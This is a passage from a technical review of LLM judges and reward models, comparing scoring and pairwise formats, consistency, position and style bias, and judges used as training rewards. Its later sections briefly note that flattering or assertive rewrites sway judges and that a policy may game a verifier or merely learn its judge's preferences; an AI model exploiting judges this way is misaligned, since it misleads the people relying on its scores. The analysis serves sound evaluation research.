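Merging lowered the score by half a point on Element and 12 points on Style. Guessing gives 50% on Style, so the merged model lost more than a third of the separate model's advantage over guessing. The general reward model scored higher than the merged one on both tests.

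The style loss may come more from using scalar models than from merging them. A scalar model can't be told which quality to judge, so the merged model's score is probably close to the sum of three separate scores. An answer with better facts can then outscore one with better style, even when the test is about style. A generative judge's prompt can name the quality to judge, so a generative judge might lose less from merging.

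### J1 with one format and with both

Whitehouse and colleagues ran the most direct test for generative judges in J1. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22,000 pairs, using comparisons only, scores only, or both. The table shows their results on PPE Correctness. Rows marked with an asterisk were calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

| Outcome (% of pairs) | Separate judges | Shared judge |
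|---|---|---|
| Comparing: right, average of the two orders | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Comparing: right in both orders | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Comparing: right in only one order* | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| Comparing: wrong in both orders* | 16.4 | 14.0 |
| Scoring: better answer higher | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| Scoring: tied | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Scoring: worse answer higher* | 17.7 | 18.9 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the shared judge beats both separate ones, which seems right for comparisons. The gain was 3.4 points on GPQA's difficult science questions and 2.7 on instruction following, but only 1.0 on MATH, where the separate judge already scored 93.3. Running the shared judge with eight random seeds changed its overall accuracy by only about 0.1, so sampling noise can't explain a gain of two points. A second training run might still give a different result.

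The gain in scoring is less convincing. Sharing reduced ties by 2.5 points, but correctly ordered pairs rose by 1.3 points and wrongly ordered pairs by 1.2, which is about what breaking the ties at random would have produced. If each tie counts as half a success, both judges score about 75.8.

The shared judge is also less stable by the reported measure, with the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rising from 14.5% to 17.0%. The accuracies imply that the share of pairs judged correctly in only one order rose much less, from 18.4% to 19.0%. The two measures should match if every verdict is either right or wrong, so some outputs were probably unreadable or tied.

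Sharing may have helped comparisons because the scoring prompt requires the judge to describe an ideal answer, which would also help in a hard comparison. But the shared judge was also trained on each pair in an extra form. Giving a pairwise judge the same amount of extra training would show how much of the gain came from the scoring task itself.

Other work suggests the same. *J4R* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Park and colleagues that training on single answers can improve comparisons. It also notes that people find relative judgments easier than absolute ones, and that the same seems to be true of generative judges.

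The 2025 UnifiedReward paper reports that its judge, which can both score and compare images and video, worked better when it learned several visual tasks together than when it learned them separately. The tests mainly combined different kinds of material, such as images and video, so they don't isolate the effect of combining scores with comparisons.

### FARE against step-checking specialists

FARE covers five judging tasks, so its results show how a broad judge compares with models built for one of them. On ProcessBench, the specialists include process reward models, which give every step a numerical score without writing reasons.

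| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser-7B | Generative specialist | 72.4 | 68.3 | 54.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| FARE-8B | Shared judge | 68.5 | 67.7 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM | Scalar specialist | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| ActPRM-7B | Scalar specialist | 82.7 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-PRM | Scalar specialist | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
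| FARE-20B | Shared judge | 89.8 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 84.4 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that FARE-8B beats StepWiser-7B, but it wins only on the two sets of olympiad-style problems and loses on the two easier sets. In their table, two scalar specialists of similar size beat FARE-8B by 10.0 and 12.5 points. A lack of suitable labels is unlikely to fully explain the gap, because FARE's training data include step labels from the project behind ActPRM. FARE-8B also had to learn four other tasks and write its verdicts as text, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two disadvantages.

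Training for the task can matter a great deal, so a suitable starting model doesn't fully explain the specialists' success. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an ordinary maths model prompted to write judgments, scored only 19.9 on the same test, while the scalar specialist from the same family scored 73.5.

FARE-20B is stronger evidence for sharing, since it beats a scalar specialist with more than three times as many parameters. Some of its performance comes from its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, which already scored 73.9. Training gpt-oss-20B only on step-checking would show whether the other four tasks helped or hurt, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

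They did try specializing the finished judge by training FARE-20B on 15,000 more pairs of coding answers, then tested the result on CodingJudgeBench. In one part of this benchmark, the judge picks the better of two sets of software tests. FARE-20B already scored 11.67 points higher than gpt-oss-20B on that part, and the extra training added another 10.48 points, so broad training had left a lot of room for improvement on this narrow task. Broad training may also have been a useful first stage, but testing that would require a comparison with gpt-oss-20B trained directly on the same 15,000 pairs.

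Specializing a shared judge can make it worse at other tasks, as happened with FLAMe's RewardBench versions. A developer who does this should therefore keep the original model for the remaining tasks, which loses some of the convenience of having one model.

### Why FARE is weaker at single ratings

Single ratings make up the smallest share of FARE's data, and only three of its 24 sources contain them. The table shows correlations with human ratings:

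| Judge | FLASK | BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B | 0.520 | 0.590 |
| LMUnit-8B | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| FARE-8B | 0.611 | 0.616 |
| FARE-20B | 0.649 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o | 0.690 | 0.650 |
| LMUnit-70B | 0.720 | 0.677 |

FARE-20B scores well below LMUnit-70B, but sharing one model across judging tasks is a poor explanation for the gap because LMUnit also learned from comparisons. Both are shared judges, trained on different mixtures of tasks. The 8-billion-parameter versions are close, with FARE slightly ahead on FLASK and LMUnit ahead on BiGGen Bench.

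The larger judges differ much more in how much computation they use. FARE-20B uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, while LMUnit-70B uses all 70 billion. FARE also writes its score as a whole number, while LMUnit calculates an expected score. If LMUnit-70B wrote its scores too, it would lose about a third of its lead on each benchmark.

Training data probably explains part of the remaining weakness. FARE-20B does no better than FARE-8B on BiGGen Bench, although it is much stronger at comparisons and step-checking. Both benchmarks use detailed scoring criteria, and LMUnit's data tests showed how much ratings with rubrics help there. FARE's three sources of ratings are all about chat. Adding more varied ratings would be a simple way to test whether the weakness comes from the data mixture or from training one model on too many tasks.

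### Is judge training necessary at all?

A developer could avoid the question of sharing by prompting a capable general model, which already uses one set of weights for every task. Better instructions may help more than further training.

OpenRS, from February 2026, supports this view. It used Qwen3-8B as the judge without further training, refined the procedure for writing and applying rubrics, and averaged 82.6. A scalar reward model trained from the same Qwen3-8B averaged 77.6. The OpenRS judge can also adopt new criteria without retraining. The comparison doesn't include a trained generative judge that follows the same rubric procedure, so it doesn't show whether training such a judge would help.

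The starting model also has a large effect on how much training adds. These are scores on JudgeBench:

| Judge | Before judge training | After |
|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| FARE-20B | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| J1-Qwen-32B, both formats | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | no judge training |

The two Llama models gained about 10 points, while Qwen3-32B, which already reasons before it answers, gained 0.6 points, or two more correct verdicts on the 350 test pairs. FARE-20B scored below the untrained Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5, which had no training as a specialist judge, scored more than 20 points above FARE-20B. The best general models have improved considerably since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the gap has probably grown.

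The case against training is weaker on other benchmarks. The next table compares FARE-20B with its starting model, the larger model in the same family, and GPT-5. ReasoningJudgeBench contains pairs that require several kinds of reasoning, such as working out causes.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
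| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| ProcessBench | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| When2Call | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |

On ReasoningJudgeBench, training closed most of the gap between the 20-billion-parameter model and one six times as large. On ProcessBench, training closed the whole gap, and FARE-20B matched GPT-5. FARE-20B also slightly outscored GPT-5 on When2Call, where related training data gave it an advantage. GPT-5 still scored far higher on tasks where the judge must decide which of two difficult answers is correct.

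This pattern makes sense because training can teach a judge what counts as a faulty step or a proper tool call, and a general model may apply a different standard. But training can't easily teach the judge to solve a hard science problem. J1's training raised Qwen3-32B's score by almost nothing on JudgeBench, but by 7.1 points on FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers meet several explicit constraints.

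Two other results suggest that training still helps smaller models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the relevant kind of data improved both scoring and comparing judges. Xu et al. (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained TIR-Judge, the 8-billion-parameter judge that runs code, to score answers, compare them and rank lists. It ranked lists about as well as Claude Opus 4, and beat other reasoning judges by up to 6.4% on scoring and 7.7% on comparisons. Running code may account for much of that, so the result is stronger evidence that training helps than that sharing one model across tasks does.

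### What a developer pays for each option

The judging format can affect training time more than whether the judge is shared or separate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, training another model with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware.

J1's output lengths help explain why. Its comparing judges settled at about 500 tokens per judgment, and its scoring judge at 300 to 400. For a single pair, one comparison therefore uses fewer tokens than two scores, although checking both orders takes about 1,000. For eight answers, scoring takes about 2,800 tokens, while comparing every pair once takes about 14,000.

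Extra computation can also make up for the weaknesses of scoring. With ties counted as failures, averaging 32 scores per answer raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter pointwise J1 from 65.0% to 74.8%, about one percentage point higher than the pairwise judge reached by voting over 32 comparisons. A team with enough computing power may not need a pairwise format to get good rankings, though averaging scores uses about 22,000 tokens per pair, compared with about 16,000 for voting.

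The savings from sharing depend on the workload. Three separate 8-billion-parameter judges need about 48 gigabytes of memory for their weights at two bytes per parameter, while one shared judge needs about 16. The difference matters to a small team that uses each judge occasionally. A company with enough work to keep several machines busy on each task would need those machines anyway, so it could run a specialized judge on each at little extra cost.

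Separate judges are easier to test, because a team only has to retest the one it changed. After updating a shared judge, the team has to check every task again, since training on better step-checking data might also change how the judge scores essays. LoRA offers a compromise, since a team can keep one copy of the main model in memory and switch the added weights for each kind of judging.

A general model behind a paid service needs no training and may be the most accurate choice for hard questions. But its provider can change or withdraw it, which makes scores from different months difficult to compare. The service may also return only text, so the developer can't calculate expected scores. A judge with downloadable weights avoids both problems and lets the developer keep confidential answers on its own machines. The stronger general model is probably worth its price for a few hundred difficult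 evaluations, but a smaller trained judge is easier to justify for millions of routine ones if the developer has tested it on the exact kind of verdict needed.

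## When one model's scores and comparisons disagree

A judge can do well on separate tests of scoring and comparing, yet contradict itself when it scores and compares the same answers. *FairJudge* gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a large general model. A user asked for a shorter version of a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe", and both answers dropped that phrase. DeepSeek-V3 gave the first answer a 6 because the omission lost an important detail, but gave the second an 8 because the same omission left the core meaning intact. When it compared the two answers, it called them a tie.

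Contradictions like this take four main forms:

| Problem | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed preference | A gets 4, B gets 3 | B is better |
| Preference despite equal scores | Both get 4 | B is better, in either order |
| Position bias | Both get 4 | Whichever answer comes first is better |
| Cycle | None needed | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

When a model gives two responses the same score but picks one in a direct comparison, the disagreement may only be due to rounding. Picking the response it scored lower is more serious, because the score order and the comparison can't both be right.

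### Why comparisons can form a cycle

If every answer has one fixed score and the higher score wins, comparisons can't form a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, A's score would have to be higher than itself.

Direct comparisons have no such constraint because each one is a separate judgment. Suppose three answers have these qualities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
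| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A judge may compare two answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and pick the one that is better on at least two of them. It can then prefer A to B for accuracy and clarity, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they give no best answer. If the judge instead scores each answer by adding up its ranks on the three qualities, all three answers tie.

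Scores rule out cycles only if each answer keeps the same score in every comparison. Suppose a judge's sampled scores are equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. A then outscores B in five of the nine possible pairings, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. Comparing averages avoids the cycle because all three are 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) confirms that ranking by the average or the most probable score never produces cycles. Some other ways of comparing score distributions can produce them, but in its tests they did so much less often than direct comparisons.

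The same paper found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Having the judge write its reasons first made cycles more common but also made the judge more accurate. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reported that the rate of such contradictions on a set of chat answers was 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

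*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed, because a count of cycles doesn't show how inconsistent the preferences are. In the cycle above, only one preference would have to change.

### How often scores and comparisons conflict

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of contradiction using answers to 580 questions from two chat benchmarks. Its baseline judges scored answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order.

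They counted a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison gave different results, including cases where only one of them gave a tie. For groups of four or five answers, they counted the share with at least one of these patterns:

- A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie

The table shows the results before and after their remedies:

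| Judge | Pairs with a conflict (%) | Groups of four with a contradiction (%) | Correct comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65 → 29.15 | 32.42 → 8.07 | 72.06 → 78.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 → 23.75 | 20.26 → 3.79 | 75.67 → 81.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 → 14.89 | 7.23 → 1.94 | 80.42 → 81.61 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 → 22.60 | 11.70 → 2.83 | 78.67 → 81.51 |

In groups of five, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's rate fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. Rates are higher for larger groups partly because a group of five answers contains ten sets of three, while a group of four contains only four such sets.

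These figures include both strict cycles and contradictions involving ties. Wang and colleagues found that most were of the second kind, which a sensible judge can produce. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 4.0, 3.7 and 3.4, and the judge can't detect differences smaller than 0.5. It will call the first two a tie and the last two a tie, but correctly prefer the first answer to the third.

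The remedy for scoring is to ask for a score on a 100-point scale, take the expected score, and convert it back to the original scale. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, just taking the expected score on the ordinary five-point scale reduced conflicts from 23.32% to 17.08%, so rounding caused a good part of the problem. The full method still left conflicts in about one pair in seven.

The remedy for comparisons uses the probabilities of the verdicts instead of recording every change of winner as a tie. For example:

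| Order | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B first | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The baseline would call this a tie because the winner changes with the order. The summed probabilities favour A, since the judge was more confident when it chose A than when it chose B. Another version keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. Adding the probabilities usually worked better, although GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with perplexity.

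The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because a tie counts as wrong when the reference label has a winner. Even breaking ties at random would therefore raise accuracy. The largest Llama model gained only 1.2 points, which could come entirely from having fewer ties.

Reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a judge more consistent. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had conflicts in 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

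### When the order of the answers changes the verdict

Position bias remains common even among models trained as judges. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on programmers' real choices between pieces of code. The fine-tuned judges were 10 to 45 points more accurate on the pairs where swapping the answers left the verdict unchanged than on all pairs, and the general models were 8 to 39 points more accurate.

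The gap was largest for Atla Selene 1 Mini on programming chats, where it agreed with people on 63.76% of the pairs it judged consistently but only 19.00% of all pairs. If every inconsistent or unreadable verdict counted as wrong, it gave a usable, consistent verdict on only about 30% of the pairs. The scalar reward models in the study had no gap because the order of a pair doesn't affect how they score it, but they were not clearly better at predicting people's choices.

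Training on more judgments can reduce position bias. Xu and colleagues measured how often FARE's verdict stayed the same after a swap, averaged over their pairwise benchmarks:

| Model | Before FARE training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 72.55% | 82.28% |
| 20 billion parameters | 77.83% | 82.92% |

The smaller model became steadily more consistent with more training data, as did an earlier judge built on Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike J1, FARE has no separate reward for consistency. Even after training, the order of the two responses changed FARE's choice in about one pair in six.

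Part of FARE's gain may reflect better judgment. If a judge is right 80% of the time in each order and its errors are independent, its two verdicts will match on 68% of pairs. At 90% accuracy, they will match on 82%, but the same is true of a judge that is wrong 90% of the time.

Position bias can affect longer lists too. Tripathi and colleagues had judges rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the order of the other two changed. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, their order changed 7.1% of the time when the replaced answer came last and 13.5% when it came first.

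### When style changes the verdict

As with length, swapping the answers can't expose a preference for confident or flattering language. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by first recording which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes unchanged. The judge evaluated the pair again:

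| Change to the losing answer | Comparisons that flipped | Score orders that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

These are averages over four judges from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers combined results from both answer orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt and differed only in style. The judges gave them equal scores in 85–93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, even though a tie was the correct verdict by the stated standard.

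Tripathi and colleagues have some evidence that scores aren't more robust only because a coarse scale hides small differences. When they made an answer that broke one or two of three instructions sound more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, but accuracy from scores hardly changed because the scores still reflected the broken instructions. Breaking an instruction is a fairly large fault, though, so the test doesn't show how scores handle subtler differences in quality.

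Other studies found that comparisons recover differences that scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where one was actually better. When it compared them directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests how well answers use a user's history, found a similar pattern. Scores put the right answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and favoured the wrong answer in about 1%. Comparisons were right 89.0% of the time, while scores would have been right about 81% of the time if ties were broken at random.

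A winner between two answers with equal scores may therefore reflect either a real difference or a superficial one. Repeating the comparison can help, because a winner that changes from run to run is a good reason to record a tie. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale, and its choice between two answers with similar scores often changed between runs. Even a consistent winner could have been chosen for its style, so a developer should also check the answers against explicit criteria.

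### FairJudge: training both modes on the same references

*FairJudge* tries to make scores and comparisons agree through training. After SFT and a DPO stage aimed at biases such as order and length, it uses GRPO on three tasks:

| Task | What the judge writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | A rubric, reasons, and A, B or tie | 2 if the choice matches the order of the reference scores, otherwise 0 |
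| Short scoring | A whole number | 2 minus the distance from the reference score, but never below 0 |
| Short comparison | Only a verdict | 2 if it matches the reference verdict, otherwise 0 |

The two short tasks train the judge to give the same verdicts without written reasons as it would with them. The 8-billion-parameter FairJudge took 79 seconds to process 1,000 examples with short outputs and almost 17 minutes with full ones.

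Although FairJudge's developers call this a consistency reward, the formula never compares the judge's own scores with its own choice. It checks each output against a reference. Suppose the reference scores are 8 for A and 6 for B:

| Judge's scores for A and B | Judge's choice | Do they agree? | Rewards for the two scores and the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | A | Yes | 2, 2, 2 |
| 8 and 6 | B | No | 2, 2, 0 |
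| 6 and 8 | B | Yes | 0, 0, 0 |

Although the second-row judge's scores and comparisons disagree, it receives a higher reward than the third-row judge, whose scores and comparisons agree but are wrong. This is sensible, because if the reward depended only on agreement, a judge could get the maximum by giving every answer a 5 and calling every pair a tie.

On its own benchmark, FairJudge's scores and comparisons agreed in 65.52% of cases, up from 60.59% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, but they still disagreed in more than a third. Agreement with the reference verdicts there rose by about as much, from 66.35% to 71.50%. On the PandaLM test set, which has human labels, it rose from 69.63% to 76.83%.

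Removing GRPO lowered agreement with the references by 2.0 to 2.7 points across three test sets. The developers did not report how consistent the judge was without GRPO, so the gain in consistency could have come mostly from the earlier stages.

They also report consistency and accuracy separately, without showing how often the judge was consistent but wrong. If both benchmark figures cover the same cases, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 28.5%. A table of right and wrong verdicts, split by whether the modes agreed, would show the actual share.

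On FairJudge's benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B (67.45% vs. 66.35%) but much less consistent (53.76% vs. 60.59%). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that a judge that gives the same output for every input would have perfect agreement. The seven judges it tested averaged 0.945 for reliability but only 0.319 for how well their verdicts responded to relevant changes in the answers.

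Inconsistency also depends on which pairs a test includes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the close pairs that cause much of the inconsistency often matter least for getting the overall ranking right. A judge can therefore look unreliable on near-ties and still rank clearly different answers well.

### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences: one scale for separate comparisons

Another approach is to use comparisons and absolute judgments for different purposes. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to order the documents found for a search query, then uses shared yes/no criteria to put the results for different queries on one scale. This addresses the anchoring problem described earlier, where comparisons within one prompt don't set the scale's starting point.

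The method has three steps:

1. A language model rates documents in groups of ten. A program keeps only the differences between the ratings and uses them to fit a Bradley–Terry score, θ, for each document.
2. The language model checks each document against five criteria, from an easy one (is it on topic?) to a hard one (does it treat the topic in depth?).
3. A statistical model uses the answers to the criteria to adjust the scores for each query.

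The third step comes from item response theory, which researchers developed to compare people who take tests. Here the documents take the test and the criteria are the questions. The probability that a document for query q meets criterion c is

P(yes) = σ(γ_c · (τ_q · θ + α_q − β_c))

The criterion's difficulty is β_c, and γ_c sets how sharply the criterion separates better documents from worse ones. Both are the same for every query. The offset α_q moves all the scores for one query up or down, and the positive factor τ_q stretches or compresses the gaps between them. The calibrated score is τ_q · θ + α_q.

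Suppose two queries each have documents with tournament scores of 1 and −1. The first query's documents meet many criteria, so its offset is 1. The second query's documents meet few, so its offset is −2. With τ_q at 1 for both and the paper's values for the criterion "directly answers the question" (a difficulty of 0.71 and a γ of 1.16), the results are:

| Query and document | Tournament score | Calibrated score | Chance of meeting the criterion |
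|---|---|---|---|
| First query, better document | 1 | 2 | 82% |
| First query, worse document | −1 | 0 | 31% |
| Second query, better document | 1 | −1 | 12% |
| Second query, worse document | −1 | −3 | 1% |

The better documents had equal tournament scores, but only the first is likely to answer its query. Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query. The tournament sets that order even when a lower-placed document ranks higher on the criteria, so the method can't correct a mistaken comparison.

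Schmidt and colleagues tested the scale against 7,080 grades from 46 human annotators. For each query, they averaged the scores and the human grades separately. Calibration raised the rank correlation between the two sets of averages from 0.538 to 0.795.

This result concerns document ranking, not chatbot answers. The annotators answered questions written to resemble the rubric, which may have helped the calibrated scores match their grades. The result has some support from a separate benchmark, for which assessors at NIST, a US standards agency, graded passages. The calibrated scores correlated with their grades at 0.649 in one year and 0.595 in another.

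Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the same method for chatbot comparisons and reinforcement learning, but they did not test either. One difficulty is that a poem and a computer program share few useful criteria, whereas the five criteria suit almost any search query. Another is that there would be less data for estimating each prompt's offset and spread. Each query in the main tests had 150 documents, which gives at least 750 yes/no answers, while a prompt with two chatbot answers would give only ten from one pass through the criteria.

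## Using the judge to rank answers and to train other models

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark matters only if its verdicts improve something else, such as the choice among several answers or the training of another model. Both uses can require very many judgments, so the compute per judgment often determines which kind of judge is practical.

### What it costs to judge many answers

Scoring n answers takes n judgments. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or twice that if the model judges each pair in both orders.

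| Answers | Score each one | Compare all pairs | All pairs, both orders | Knockout tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 99 |

A rubric adds more calls if the judge checks each criterion separately. With four criteria, scoring eight answers takes 32 calls, and comparing every pair takes 112. Putting all the criteria in one prompt avoids the extra calls but makes each prompt longer.

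A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 comparisons to pick a winner from n answers, because each comparison eliminates one. But a single mistake can eliminate the best answer. If the judge is right in 80% of matches, the best of eight answers wins all three of its matches about 51% of the time (0.8³). If the judge compares all pairs instead, that answer wins 5.6 of its seven matches on average, and each mistake loses it only one win. A knockout is also a poor source of rewards, because the four answers that lose in the first round all get the same rank.

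Another compromise is to compare every answer with one fixed reference answer, which takes n comparisons. The reference has to be about as good as the answers. If it is much worse, every answer beats it and gets the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Using the probability of the verdict as the reward, instead of the verdict itself, would preserve some of the differences between answers.

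### Picking the best of ten answers

Xu and colleagues gave FARE sets of ten answers written by other models and measured how often its final choice was correct. FARE compared the answers in pairs, without writing critiques. In the table, "no judge" is the score of the answering model's greedy answer, produced by always taking the most probable next token. "Perfect choice" is the score of a judge that picks a correct answer whenever there is one. CHAMP contains competition-style maths problems, and BigCodeBench contains programming tasks.

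| Test, and the model that wrote the answers | No judge | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.70 | 35.73 | 50.83 | 53.47 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.99 | 70.17 | 79.98 | 82.78 |
| CHAMP, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.26 | 34.07 | 44.07 | 60.00 |
| CHAMP, Qwen2.5-32B | 75.19 | 70.00 | 77.78 | 85.56 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.67 | 34.82 | 41.84 | 56.84 |
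| BigCodeBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 45.44 | 43.86 | 46.93 | 62.63 |

Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH more than doubled when FARE-20B chose among its answers, which is 91% of the improvement a perfect judge could have made. Most of that gain came from training FARE-20B as a judge, because gpt-oss-20B, the model it started from, reached only 29.83 when choosing among the same answers. But FARE's training data include problems from the MATH dataset, although the team removed overlaps with the test. On CHAMP and BigCodeBench, which are not among its training sources, FARE-20B achieved 48% and 40% of the possible improvement for Llama 3.1 8B.

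Using a judge to pick answers can also lower the score. FARE-8B did so in five of the 24 combinations of test and model, always with one of the three larger models. The worst case was Qwen2.5-32B on CHAMP, where the figures are consistent with 14 fewer correct answers on a test of 270 problems. Random sampling may give slightly worse answers than the greedy method, so a judge has to make up for that before it helps. FARE-20B improved the score in all 24 combinations, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a point.

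### Checking answers during training

Judging is easier when the correct answer is known. In reinforcement learning on questions with reference answers, developers often use a program that compares the text of the model's answer with the reference. The program may reject "reduced atmospheric pressure" when the reference is "lower air pressure", and the model then gets no reward for a correct answer. On VerifyBench-Hard, a rule-based checker called Math-Verify was right 32.5% of the time, far less often than either FARE model.

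Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from several fields and changed only the verifier. A correct answer received a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from the reference answer's. This penalty probably helps to stop a model from listing several possible answers so that the verifier accepts one. The table shows averages over six tests of maths, science and general knowledge. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative gains the team reports.

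| Verifier | Average after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3 |
| String matching | about 39.6 |
| General-Verifier, a model trained on this kind of data | about 41.3 |
| FARE-8B | about 43.1 |
| FARE-20B | 45.2 |

Training with FARE-20B as the verifier gave a score about 5.6 points higher than training with string matching, a relative gain of 14.1%. So roughly half of the rise from 34.3 came from reinforcement learning with a crude verifier, and the other half came from using a better one. The model trained with FARE-20B also matched or slightly beat General-Reasoner-7B, an earlier model given the same kind of training, on three of the tests with 77% fewer training prompts.

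### Comparisons and scores as rewards

Essays and advice have no reference answer, so the judge has to supply the whole reward. *MatrixReward*, the October 2026 paper whose comparisons beat independent scores in the first section, shows one way to do this. Qwen3-8B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged them on three to five criteria. The method turns the verdicts into rewards as follows:

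1. The judge compares every pair of answers on every criterion. An answer's win rate on a criterion is its wins plus half its ties, divided by seven.
2. A program gives more weight to criteria on which the win rates vary widely and don't simply repeat the pattern of another criterion. It combines these weights with the importance that the rubric assigns.
3. The program builds two imaginary answers, one with the best weighted result that any answer achieved on each criterion and one with the worst.
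4. Each answer's reward is D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻), where D⁺ is its distance from the best profile and D⁻ its distance from the worst.

The method can also start from independent scores on each criterion, which gives a fairly direct comparison. DAPO, in the last row, is a variant of GRPO that used one overall score per answer.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average | Judge tokens |
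|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one call per criterion | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 | 2.00 billion |
| Comparisons, all criteria in one call | 83.45 | 40.90 | 61.09 | 63.47 | 62.23 | 0.52 billion |
| Independent scores on each criterion | 72.33 | 36.91 | 60.40 | 61.81 | 57.86 | not given |
| DAPO | 68.22 | 33.45 | 61.07 | 61.63 | 56.09 | 0.07 billion |

Nearly two-thirds of the lead over independent scores comes from AlpacaEval 2. On WildBench and WritingBench the difference is less than two points. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare each answer with another model's, which may favour a model trained by comparison.

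A bigger problem with all these figures is that the same Qwen model judged the answers in both training and testing, so a policy (the model in training) that had merely learned this judge's preferences would also score well. A policy may learn those preferences more effectively from comparisons, because confident or flattering language easily sways pairwise judges. Tests with a different judge, or with people, would show how much of the gain is real.

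The method of combining the verdicts also matters, since replacing steps 3 and 4 with a weighted average of the win rates lowered the score to 59.83. Two tournament methods in the same comparison, ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO, scored 58.62 and 57.82, better than DAPO but well below the score from comparing all pairs.

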